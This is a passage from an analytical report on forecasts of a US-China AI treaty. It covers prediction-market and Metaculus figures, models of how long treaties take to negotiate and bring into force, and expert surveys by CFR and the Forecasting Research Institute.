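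The rate also shows how much a forecast should fall because time passes. In October 2024 forecasters gave a 20% chance that the two countries would be party to a treaty by 2030. At the same yearly rate, that chance should have been 17% ten months later. Forecasters gave 16%, so they had hardly become more pessimistic about the years up to 2030. Their forecast for 2035 fell from 30% to 25%, and the passing of time explains only about half of that drop. If nothing else had changed since June 2026, the 9% for a frontier limit would have fallen to about 7% by late November, and the 5% for an AGI treaty to about 4%.

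### Whether a falling rate makes sense

The rates for becoming party to a treaty drop by more than a third after 2030, which is odd if governments will grow more worried as AI improves. But forecasters may expect the two countries to have the most to gain from a limit in the late 2020s, after which one of them may be too far ahead to want it. Or they may think that if a government has watched AI advance until 2030 without agreeing to anything, it never will.

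The second reason can produce a falling rate even if the world never changes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one in three chance that the US and Chinese governments are willing to conclude a treaty. If they are willing, they have a 14% chance of concluding one each year, and if not, they never will. This gives a 16% chance of a treaty within 4.4 years and 25% within 9.4 years, which matches the August 2025 figures. As the years pass without a treaty, the forecaster should increasingly suspect that the governments are unwilling. If there is still no treaty by 2030, the chance that they are willing has dropped from 33% to about 20%, which lowers the yearly chance of a treaty from almost 5% to under 3%.

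The fall could also come from how people answer. Someone who enters a separate number for each deadline may not raise the number enough for later deadlines. Some people may also have read "by 2030" as including the year 2030. In that case the 16% covered 5.4 years and implied 3.2% a year, so the later fall would be smaller.

For each deadline, Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The median forecaster for 2030 may not be the median forecaster for 2035, so the two medians together may not match any one forecaster's view.

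The evidence that the rate falls over time is also weak. If the 3.9% rate had continued until 2035, the August 2025 forecast for that year would have been 31% instead of 25%. Forecasters on the same question had given 30% a month earlier. The January 2025 forecast for a signed treaty implied a slightly higher rate after 2030. Some decline is reasonable because nobody knows how willing the governments are, but these groups of forecasters are too small to establish its size.

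### When there is no median year

The median year of a forecast is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The question about becoming party to a treaty has never had a median year, because its highest published probability is 40% by 2040, from July 2025, and the forecast does not cover later years.

Anyone who names a year must therefore assume a rate for the years the forecast doesn't cover. The August 2025 figures stop at 25% by 2035. If the rate then stayed at 2.2% a year, the cumulative probability would reach 50% in late 2052. If the rate returned to 3.9%, the probability would reach 50% in early 2045. For the example forecaster who doubts that the governments are willing, the probability can never exceed 33%, so the median is "never".

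The same forecaster could truthfully give a much earlier date if asked when a treaty would arrive, assuming one ever does. The median date would then be about March 2030. "Probably never" and "2030, if it happens at all" describe the same beliefs, and a headline that left out "if it happens at all" would be badly misleading.

The question about a signed treaty does yield a median, but it moved about seven years later between January and August 2025. The January figures cross 50% in late 2032. The August figures only just reach 50% at the last deadline, which puts the median at the start of 2040. The legal meaning of a signature did not change in that time, and the number of forecasters grew from 19 to 26.

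The median date for a cap on computing power may be even later. On 4 June 2026, 106 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 39.9% chance of US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050. The American government could hardly honour a cap agreed with China without restricting its own companies. If the question covers restrictions of that kind, such an agreement should also have less than an even chance before 2050.

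### The gap between "signed" and "party to"

In August 2025, forecasters gave a 26% chance that a treaty would be signed by 2030 and a 16% chance that the two countries would be party to one by then. For 2035, the figures were 40% and 25%. There has to be some gap between the two, because a signed treaty may still be awaiting ratification at the deadline.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap this delay explains. It assumes, for illustration, that every treaty takes two years from signature to entry into force. To be party to a treaty by 2030, the two countries would then have to sign it before 2028. At the 6.6% yearly rate of August 2025, the chance of that is 15%, close to the 16% that forecasters gave. To be party to one by 2035, they would have to sign before 2033. The chance of that is 35%, but forecasters gave only 25%, so in this model the delay accounts for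 about a third of the gap.

Treaties that never enter into force, like the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, might explain the rest. If three in ten signed treaties failed for good, the model would match the 2035 figure but not the 2030 one, for which it would give about 11%. It would match both if 38% of signed treaties failed and the others took effect immediately. Few forecasters are likely to think the US Senate works that way, though a president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement.

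Differences between the two groups of forecasters more plausibly explain the remaining gap. The questions had 22 and 26 forecasters, not necessarily the same people. If the same people had been considering the same treaty, their forecasts should have moved together. But the chance of a signed treaty by 2035 fell by 19 points between January and August 2025, while the chance of being party to one fell by only five points between December and August.

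A few newcomers could have caused much of the larger drop without anyone changing their mind. The median of 19 forecasts is the tenth from the bottom. If seven more people join and all of them give lower numbers than anyone before, the new median lies between the original sixth and seventh. (This ignores the extra weight that Metaculus gives to recent forecasts, which would push the median lower still.)

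A small group can still produce good forecasts if its members have strong records. The Institute for Security and Technology, for example, used Metaculus' Pro Forecasters for its study of US-China confidence-building measures. Any user can answer the treaty questions, and there is no sign that the few who did are unusually skilled. The 144 and 110 forecasters of June 2026 may not be unusually skilled either, but moving their median would take more than a handful of new forecasters.

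The questions also differ in what they count. A treaty that only monitored AI development would count for the "signed" question but presumably not for one about limiting AGI. That may explain much of the difference between 26% in August 2025 and 5% in June 2026. The passing of time explains about four of those 21 points. Because the two groups of forecasters also differ, we can't tell from these numbers how likely forecasters think a monitoring-only treaty is.

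### Prices without trades

The price in a prediction market is informative because someone who thinks it is wrong can make money by correcting it. When hardly anyone trades, mistakes go uncorrected. Manifold's market on a shared safety benchmark showed 25% in May 2026, but that was just the starting price, since nobody had placed a bet. The automated system that wrote the question had published its own estimate of 7% on the same page.

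The 34% for a treaty with hardware mechanisms is hardly more reliable. The market's three traders had bet a total of 40 mana across its five options, and two of the other options stood at exactly 50%, where an option with no trades normally starts. A treaty that depends on special chips should also be less likely than one that need not use them, yet its price was several times the June 2026 figures for an agreement of any design. Some of that difference could come from the rules, which allow a non-binding treaty that only monitors AI development, but the market is too small to justify looking for a deeper explanation.

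A few bets can also move a market's probability a long way. The research agreement option in Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* fell by a third, from 9% on 7 March 2026 to 6% three days later. In between, four more people joined the market and traders bet about 500 mana across all its options. The moratorium market had only nine traders and about 3,300 mana in total trading when it showed 23%.

A question that appeared on both platforms and has since closed provides a clearer test. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) is about whether at least three leading developers would jointly commit before 2026 to constrain their AI's capabilities. On 2 November 2025, 59 forecasters gave this a 0.5% chance. Three days earlier, the probability on Manifold was still 14%, on a page that linked to the Metaculus question. Only nine people had traded there, for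 a total of 271 mana.

Anyone who trusted the Metaculus figure could have bet on No on Manifold and made a return of about 16% in two months. Some traders eventually did, and by 16 December Manifold's probability had fallen from 14% to 2%. Total trading had risen to 1,556 mana by then, though only two more traders had joined. The event did not happen. One case proves little about which platform is better, but the 14% lasted because nobody had bet against it.

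Real money does not solve the problem by itself. In May 2026, *US x China tariff agreement by May 31?*, a page on the data site Orrery, showed a Polymarket contract on a trade deal priced at 41 cents, with a spread of 17 cents between what a buyer must pay and what a seller receives. If 41 cents was the midpoint, buyers were paying nearly 50 cents and sellers were getting less than 33. The price had jumped 15 points in an hour but was unchanged over the day. People traded only $2,700 that day, even though the subject was prominent and the deadline was that month. With the same spread, a contract on an AI treaty would be useless for telling a 5% chance from a 10% chance.

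### The cost of locking up money

Traders corrected the price of the contract on the AI developers' statement when its deadline was weeks away. A treaty contract may tie up their money for years, and the interest they would give up can deter them from correcting a wrong price, even in a heavily traded market.

Suppose that in December 2026 an exchange sells a contract for five cents that pays one dollar if the United States and China sign an AI treaty before 2030. The opposite contract, which pays one dollar if they don't, costs 95 cents. Someone certain that there will be no treaty can buy the opposite contract and collect a dollar in just over three years, a return of about 1.7% a year before fees. If a savings account pays 4%, the trader is better off leaving the money there.

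With interest at 4%, a dollar due in January 2030 is worth about 89 cents in December 2026. Even a trader who is certain the treaty will not happen will pay no more than that for a No share, so the treaty contract could stay at 11 cents even if every trader knew the treaty would not happen.

More generally, let *r* be the interest rate, *t* the years until the contract pays, and *p* the probability that a trader believes. The trader will buy Yes only if it costs less than

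*p* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

and will buy No only if the price of Yes is above

1 − (1 − *p*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

A trader who believes the probability is 5% has no reason to trade while the price is between 4.4 and 15.8 cents. The price could therefore settle at three times the believed probability without giving anyone a reason to correct it, but it could not fall much below that probability. This is why long-dated contracts on unlikely events tend to be overpriced. Some exchanges reduce the distortion by paying interest on open positions.

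The range widens as the deadline gets further away. In March 2026, a real-money version of the moratorium market would have had almost eight years left to run. At 4% interest, traders who were certain of No would have had no financial reason to push the price of Yes below 26 cents, which is above the 23% that Manifold showed. Mana earns no bank interest, but users have a limited amount and can bet it on questions that close next month instead. Manifold could therefore show 23% even if all nine traders thought a moratorium had almost no chance.

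Metaculus avoids this cost because its users do not stake anything, but they also have less reason to return to a question that will not close until 2040. The forecast for becoming party to a treaty was the same in December 2024 as in October for all three later deadlines, although in between Donald Trump had won the American presidential election and Biden and Xi had made their statement on nuclear weapons. The forecasters may have thought the two events cancelled out, but it is at least as likely that few of them had looked at the question again.

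## How long an agreement would take to negotiate and bring into force

Some forecasters estimate the steps toward an agreement separately, because a single probability for 2030 doesn't show them. Governments must first want an agreement, then negotiate and sign a text, bring it into force, and finally get inspections or other checks working.

Each stage takes time and may never be completed. To estimate the chance of a working agreement, a forecaster multiplies the chances of completing each stage, given that the previous one was completed. If each of the four stages has a 70% chance, the chance of a working agreement is about 24%. To estimate the date, the forecaster adds up how long the stages would take.

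### Guest's estimate of four years

Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2023. It concerns a US-China agreement he called CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards). CHARTS would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with goals their makers did not intend. Governments would judge a run's danger from indicators such as its size, check compliance through inspections and mechanisms built into chips, and keep AI chips away from countries outside the agreement.

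Guest thought this would almost certainly have to wait for a "risk awareness moment", after which people worry so much about extreme AI risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. He gave a 90% chance that CHARTS would need such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and a 60% chance that it would need one among the general public.

Guest assumed that the moment had come for elites and the public in both countries, and that at least ten people were working full time to promote the agreement. On those assumptions, he gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree informally on what they wanted, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow, which makes about 40% for both. He defined serious talks as ones that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first, so the 40% already includes the risk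 that negotiations fail. He looked for data on how often proposed agreements come about and found none, so the 60% and the 70% are his own judgement.

He had more evidence for the duration. He averaged five groups of past agreements, giving each a weight:

| Group | Weight | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian strategic arms control | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
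| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Those of them that a great power proposed and that concern security | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered this to about four, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry, and gave a 90% chance that the true figure is between two and eight years.

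The durations in the table have different start and end points. For the first two groups, Guest counted from the start of formal talks to signature. For the inspection agreements, he counted from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its inspection agreement took effect. That group contributes 1.9 years to the 4.5-year average, and the other groups average 3.3 years. The last two groups run from the first written proposal to signature. They come from the data behind *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011), which cover 168 agreements and so account for half of Guest's weighting. Guest's own forecast starts earlier still, at the risk awareness moment, although he expected formal talks to begin within months of it. The range of two to eight years is wide enough to cover most of these differences, so it deserves more trust than the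 four-year figure.

### Fast and slow treaties

The next table shows how long nine agreements took. Most of the dates for the arms control treaties come from *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett 2025), a study for the Secure World Foundation that draws on interviews with 21 negotiators and other experts. Durations are approximate where only the starting year is known.

| Agreement | Formal talks began | Text adopted or signed | Time taken | Further wait until in force |
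|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | 9 months | 15 months |
| New START (US-Russian nuclear arms) | 2009 | April 2010 | 1 year | 10 months |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1962 | August 1963 | Over 1 year | 2 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2022 | May 2024 | 2 years | Not in force after 30 months |
| SALT I (US-Soviet nuclear arms) | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2½ years | 4 months |
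| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | July 1968 | 3 years | 20 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1993 | September 1996 | 3 years | Not in force after 30 years |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | 3½ years | Not in force after 18 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1984 | September 1992 | 8 years | 4 years 8 months |

Most of these texts took one to three and a half years, which makes Guest's four years seem slightly slow. But those counts start with formal talks, which can begin years after governments take up the subject. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took less than two weeks counting only the final talks in Moscow, but nearly five years counting from 1958, when American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating about nuclear tests. Governments were already discussing a draft chemical weapons treaty in 1968, 24 years before the final text.

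The fast treaties mostly built on earlier work. New START replaced an earlier treaty, and both countries still had inspectors who had worked under it. The Montreal Protocol followed a 1985 framework convention and more than a decade of research on the ozone layer. Bennett found that states usually settle definitions and ways of checking compliance years or even decades before a treaty is politically possible. AI negotiators have some drafts, such as the one from MIRI, but no earlier US-China treaty to build on. If a risk awareness moment came tomorrow, they would have to do some of this preparation during the talks.

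An AI training limit also has several features that Bennett associates with failure. The strongest is that the technology's civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Limits on quantities also tend to be harder to agree than bans on particular behaviour, and talks that include verification are less likely to finish, although the resulting treaties work better. The Chemical Weapons Convention overcame similar obstacles, but it took eight years and the end of the Cold War, and people involved told Bennett that its existence was close to a miracle.

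The evidence for Guest's assumption that fear speeds up agreements is mixed. The Limited Test Ban Treaty came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Pandemic Agreement followed a disease that killed at least 20 million people, yet governments could adopt it only by postponing its hardest part, an annex on sharing data about new pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), poorer countries want guaranteed access to those vaccines in return for their data, while richer ones want researchers to get the data quickly and easily. Despite that headline, the treaty has not been signed, because it does not open for signature until the annex is done. Negotiators now hope to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS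 Annex* (2026). Countries can start to consider ratification only after that, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. By May 2027, almost five and a half years will have passed since governments decided to negotiate the treaty.

Two governments should be able to move faster than all the members of the World Health Organization. But the dispute over the annex is about who gives something up first, and the United States and China could easily have the same dispute over chips and inspections.

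### The negotiations that are missing

All the durations given so far come from negotiations that produced a text. This creates selection bias, because negotiations that stalled or never began are left out. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons, and governments have still not negotiated one. Averages of treaty durations exclude cases like this, although forecasters should worry about them.

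If six of ten negotiations succeed, three of them within three years, and the other four never do, a new negotiation has a 30% chance of succeeding within three years. Someone who looks only at the six treaties will put the chance at 50%.

The bias is worse because a list of completed agreements leaves out negotiations that are still under way when it is compiled. Slower negotiations are more likely to be left out for this reason. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, which presents research by the economists Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose, gives an average of 28 months for 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009. The European Union and the South American bloc Mercosur had been negotiating for about a decade by 2009, but their agreement could not be in the sample because they did not reach a deal in principle until 2019.

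Bennett chose treaties partly because they had many ratifications and good compliance, so the sample favours successes even among concluded treaties. Concluded treaties can also fail to take effect. UIA, an association that collects data on international organisations, records that only 43 of 53 inter-American treaties had entered into force by July 1984.

Guest avoids part of this problem by estimating the chance of success separately from the duration. His estimate of about four years applies only to the roughly 40% of cases in which serious talks occur, so quoting it without the 40% reintroduces the bias.

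### From signature to working inspections

Guest thought there was a 70% chance that, within six months of signature, CHARTS would be either fully in force or "informally mostly followed". Informal adherence is a much easier condition to meet than full entry into force.

The number of countries that must ratify a treaty greatly affects how long it takes to enter into force. A bilateral treaty needs only two (*Delayed Ratification*, 2011), while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs 44 named countries, any of which can block it.

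Bilateral treaties can be slow too, though. Between 1972 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed nine sets of limits on nuclear weapons or tests, counting the two SALT I agreements as one and leaving out amendments. Only two of the nine, SALT I and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, took effect within six months of being signed, compared with Guest's 70%. Two more took ten to twelve months, START I took over three years, and two treaties on underground explosions took 14 and 16 years. SALT II and START II never entered into force.

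Governments can reduce the effect of a delay between signing and entry into force by observing a treaty's limits informally. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would respect SALT II, which never entered into force, and broadly did so until 1986. But they could count each other's missile silos by satellite, which cannot be done for the computations inside a data centre. An informal AI limit would therefore depend on far more trust, or on inspections that begin before the treaty takes effect.

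Governments can also benefit from signing a treaty and delaying ratification. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, makes this argument about the Council of Europe's AI convention. Signatories can already present themselves as supporters of AI rules based on human rights, while ratification may require legal reviews and new domestic rules. Once the convention took effect, a conference of its parties would also begin interpreting the text and monitoring them. Governments would have less reason to delay after a real scare, when leaders would want the limits to work. There is little evidence on how long ratification takes. Onderco and Vignoli (2025) describe *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, which covers delays from 1976 to 2020, as the first comprehensive study of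 them.

Inspections can start soon after a treaty takes effect if the parties already know what to inspect. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they began a month after it took effect. An AI agreement would first need a list of where the chips are and a tested way to check what they are used for. Guest assumed that negotiators would work out most of this during the talks, which is plausible if the talks last four years but much less so if they last one.

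### The Bristol forecast

Guest left open whether an agreement could come in time to prevent a catastrophe. Later in 2023, a report written at the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to answer this question. Considering only policy elites, it estimated a 44% chance that a risk awareness moment was already under way in the United States and a 57% chance in China. If the moment had not yet come, it estimated a 60% chance of one by 2026.

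The Bristol author guessed that negotiations would then take one to two years, but used Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had studied the subject more closely. The report also repeated Guest's 70% as the chance that an agreement would have legal force within six months, but left out his alternative of informal compliance. It allowed another six to twelve months for oversight to work in practice, or as little as one to three months with good preparation.

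The report supported the last estimate with the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which allows surveillance flights over other members' territory. Governments set up the treaty's commission in 1992, the year they signed it, but official flights could not begin until the treaty took effect in 2002. The commission therefore had no official flights to oversee for its first decade.

The report based its deadline on a review of forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The review gave a 10% chance of this by 2025 and 50% by 2045. The report concluded that there was "at least a 40% chance" of having enough time to put CHARTS into practice before it stopped being useful.

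The published version does not show how the inputs produce the 40%. One possible reconstruction assumes that the risk awareness moment comes at the end of 2026. Four years of talks, six months to enter into force and up to a year to set up oversight would then be complete by mid-2032. Linear interpolation between the review's two figures gives a 76% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then. Multiplying this by the 60% chance of a risk awareness moment gives 46%, close to the report's 40%.

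The result changes considerably if the same inputs are read differently. If the 60% applies only to worlds where the United States had not already had its moment, the chance of one by 2026 is 44% plus 60% of the remaining 56%, or 78%, which makes the final figure 59%. Counting moments that come after 2026 but still leave enough time would raise it further.

The Bristol figure of 40% is the chance that governments have enough time for an agreement, but they may not use that time. Guest gave only a 40% chance that they would negotiate seriously, even after a risk awareness moment. Including that second probability lowers the 46% to 18% and the 59% to 24%. Quoting the Bristol figure as the chance of an agreement therefore probably overstates that chance by about a factor of two.

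The length of the talks matters little if the deadline is as distant as 2045. Replacing Guest's four years with the Bristol author's guess of one to two raises the estimate from 46% to only about 48%. But many forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner, and with a 2030 deadline, the same change could determine whether an agreement is possible.

Multiplying the figures also assumes that when governments become alarmed is unrelated to when transformative AI arrives. The two are probably linked, since rapid AI progress is one of the things most likely to alarm governments. If so, the alarm will tend to come when little time is left, and the true chance is lower than the product.

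The 60% forecast is hard to judge, even with 2026 almost over, because no official event marks the point at which extreme measures become "possible". Trump's November rejection of global regulation is evidence that the people who would have to negotiate are not worried enough, and it is stronger than the evidence from Representative Ansari's call for a pause, which shows that some American politicians are.

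### A worked example from January 2027

Suppose, despite that evidence, that the risk awareness moment comes on 1 January 2027 and the two governments negotiate seriously. This example uses Guest's range and central estimate for the time to signature. For the wait until entry into force, it uses SALT I as the fast case, New START as the middle case and START I as the slow case. It allows one month, six months or a year for inspections.

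| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to signature | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Signed | January 2029 | January 2031 | January 2035 |
| Wait for entry into force | 4 months | 10 months | 3 years 4 months |
| In force | May 2029 | November 2031 | May 2038 |
| Time to set up inspections | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year |
| Inspections working | June 2029 | May 2032 | May 2039 |

The outer columns are less likely than they look, because they require every stage to be fast or every stage to be slow. The table also has no column for failure, although Guest estimates a 60% chance that the talks it assumes would not take place.

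Guest imagined a roughly lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow cases. If its median is four years and 90% of it lies between two and eight, the chance of signature within three years is about 25%. Multiplying by his 40% gives the chance of a signed agreement before 2030:

0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

The same method gives a 38% chance before 2035. If the moment came a year later, in January 2028, the chance before 2030 would drop from 10% to 2%.

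In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance of a US-China treaty limiting AGI before 2030. With Guest's numbers, reaching 5% would require an even chance of a risk awareness moment by the start of 2027. Few of the 110 forecasters can have believed that, so they probably thought that the two governments could act faster than Guest expected, or that a treaty would not need a risk awareness moment.

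A temporary agreement can be quicker to negotiate. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements, those without a fixed end took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. If a fixed term, such as the five years Finke proposes, cut Guest's median from four years to two, the chance of signature before 2030 in the worked example would rise from 10% to about 33%. The 33% figure is too optimistic, because some of the treaties behind Guest's estimate, including New START, already had fixed terms, and governments may choose short terms for subjects that are easy to settle anyway. Even so, a temporary cap that the president could accept without a Senate vote has a much better chance of arriving this decade than a permanent treaty.

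## What surveyed experts expect

No large survey seems to have published experts' probabilities of an international AI agreement by a particular year. Two surveys from spring 2026 come close. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts about a binding AI treaty, but they could answer only in words such as "unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, asked AI experts for the probability that a government would restrict the release of an AI model in its own country. Together, the results suggest that experts expect governments to act on AI separately well before they act jointly.

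### The CFR survey

CFR emailed its individual and corporate members and members of the Council of Councils, its international network of foreign policy institutes. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in mid-May, so some people answered before that news and others after.

The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how coherent or fragmented international AI governance would be by 2035. Respondents moved a slider between two extremes. At one end, all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms, and at the other, each runs its own competing framework. Brandt and Segal report the answers in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), using a scale where 100 is fully coherent. More than 80% of scores were below 50, and 52% were below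 30. The mean was 32 and the median 29.

A score of 29 describes a world about three tenths of the way from competing frameworks to common rules, not a 29% probability. That world could have a US-China cap on training, if most other countries kept their own rules, or no agreement at all. The answers therefore show that few of these experts expect a worldwide system, but not how many would rule out a US-China deal.

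Only 5% thought domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, would keep pace with AI. Institutions that fall behind would also make a treaty harder to enforce, since governments would rely on them to make companies obey it.

Of the 232 people who described themselves, 84% were based in North America and 3%, about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey provides almost no evidence of what Chinese experts expect. While 73% placed their knowledge of international relations in the top two of five levels, only 39% did so for the technical side of AI. Brandt and Segal do not claim that the sample represents any wider population. The Atlantic Council had a more varied sample for *Global Foresight 2036*, a survey about the next ten years. The 447 strategists and other specialists who answered in late 2025 came from 72 countries, and only about half were US citizens.

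The makeup of the CFR sample affected at least one result. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over, the largest age group. If there were fewer developers, an agreement would need fewer parties, so a younger sample might also have judged the prospects for a treaty differently. Brandt and Segal do not break down the governance answers by age.

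### "Likeliest" does not mean "likely"

CFR also asked respondents how likely it was that a multilateral treaty placing legally binding obligations on the development or deployment of frontier AI would be in force by 2035. The treaty had to include verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting. CFR's example was the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Council of Europe's AI convention would probably not count even if it took effect, because it has no comparable inspections.

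There were five possible answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Brandt and Segal's text does not say how many people chose each one. The survey's best-known finding about the United States and China comes from the next question, which was conditional. It asked who would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. Respondents could choose:

- the United States and close partners
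- the European Union
- a US-China bilateral agreement
- a process led by the United Nations
- a coalition of states from the Global South
- a private initiative that states later adopted
- another answer of their own

Respondents chose a US-China agreement most often, but with seven options, it could have received far less than half of the answers.

An expert could choose the US-China option whether they gave a binding framework a 4% or a 60% chance by 2035. If an expert at 4% thought there was an even chance that a US-China agreement would be the driver of any framework that did emerge, they would choose that option while giving the whole sequence of events a 2% chance. Brandt and Segal evidently do not read the result as a prediction that it will happen, since they call the bilateral route "a dim prospect" in a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*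 (2026).

The conditional question also concerns a bilateral deal that leads to a multilateral framework, so it doesn't cover a case in which the United States and China cap training and no other country joins. Fewer people answered this question than the title of the shorter article suggests. At most 243 of the 362 respondents did, because it was in the third section of the questionnaire and 119 answered only the first two.

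Even if the answers to the treaty question were published, they would not show when the experts expect a treaty. Someone who expects a treaty in 2036 and someone who expects none ever could both choose "very unlikely". People also use the same words for different probabilities. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that both countries would be party to an AI treaty by 2035. A foreign policy expert who agreed with them might choose "unlikely", but so might one who put the chance at 5%.

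### How events would change governance

CFR asked respondents how each of seven possible events would change their estimates if it occurred within three years. Brandt and Segal give governance results for four of these events. A dash means the figure is missing from their text.

| Event | Governance becomes more coherent | Governance becomes more fragmented | Minimal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding international AI treaty | Over 70% | – | – |
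| Serious AI accident | Over 70% | – | 9% |
| Large protests against AI | 44% | – | 35% |
| US-China conflict | – | 53% | – |

The result for a treaty is almost true by definition, because a binding treaty is a set of common rules. More surprisingly, over a fifth of respondents may have expected no such improvement. Perhaps they imagined a treaty without the United States or China, since CFR did not say which countries would join.

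CFR asked respondents to rate each event separately, so the same person could say that both an accident and a treaty would make governance more coherent. It did not ask which event was most likely to trigger change, so the shorter article is wrong to say that more than 70% of respondents called an accident "the most likely trigger for change". That figure also includes people who expected only a slight improvement, and it does not measure how likely they thought an accident was.

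More than 60% of respondents thought a serious accident would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. If they are right, an accident could make an agreement easier both by making governments more willing and by leaving fewer developers to monitor. Forty-three percent thought a treaty would also concentrate AI. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents were thinking of Cold War arms control, which was meant to limit the number of nuclear powers.

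The US-China questionnaire item combined military conflict with an "acute crisis", although the two could have opposite effects on the chances of an agreement. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, but it would hardly have followed a war. Brandt and Segal interpret the 53% as a judgement about conflict, which they think would rule out a bilateral agreement. The survey cannot show what respondents would expect after a crisis that frightened both governments and then ended peacefully.

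### When a government will restrict an AI model

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

In Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June 2026), panelists forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. The institute's summary has no figure for the public, whose view may well differ, as it did on another question in the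 same wave. The public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%.

The experts' forecasts imply that the chance of a national restriction, if none has come earlier, is about 18% a year between 2028 and 2030 and about 16% a year from then until 2034. The Metaculus forecasts of June 2026 implied a chance of 1.4% to 3.6% a year for US-China limits. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that informed people consider a national restriction several times more likely than US-China limits.

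Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also expected the European Union to be able to act from August 2026, when powers under Article 93 of its AI Act were due to take effect. Those who expected a later date thought such voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not whether a company may publish it.

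Most of the 50% chance of a restriction by 2030 does not depend on a disaster happening first. Experts gave a 25% chance that the first harm event of the size described above would come by 2031, assuming one happens by 2050. Multiplying this by the 62% chance that one does happen by 2050 gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, though multiplying medians is only approximate. Even if every such event led to a restriction, that would explain less than a third of the 50%.

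On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction under the question's rules because Anthropic had already released both models.

### From a national restriction to an international agreement

A government can restrict a model without asking other countries, and can later lift the restriction without breaking a promise to them. The LEAP question doesn't mention China, so it could resolve Yes without a change in Chinese policy. A single blocked release would be enough for a Yes, even if the developer had already trained the model and kept using it internally.

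A national restriction could still make an agreement more likely. A government that had blocked a release would have shown that it was willing and legally able to stop one of its own companies. It would also have a reason to want the same limit abroad, because its companies would be losing business to foreign rivals.

But some restrictions would work against an agreement. The June directive took two models away from foreigners but not Americans, so it was more like the chip controls China already resents than like mutual restraint. Voters and politicians might also feel less need for a treaty once their own government had acted. A restriction that applied equally to domestic users would be better evidence that a government might accept an international limit, though still weak evidence about China.

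### The treaty question LEAP could ask

None of the LEAP findings published for Waves 4, 8 and 9 includes a forecast of an AI treaty. Wave 4 covered AI research, company valuations and infrastructure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Wave 8 mainly covered the speed and effects of AI progress. The first three waves covered AI's influence on areas such as work, science and medicine. If the panel has forecast a treaty, it most likely did so in a separate wave on security and geopolitics.

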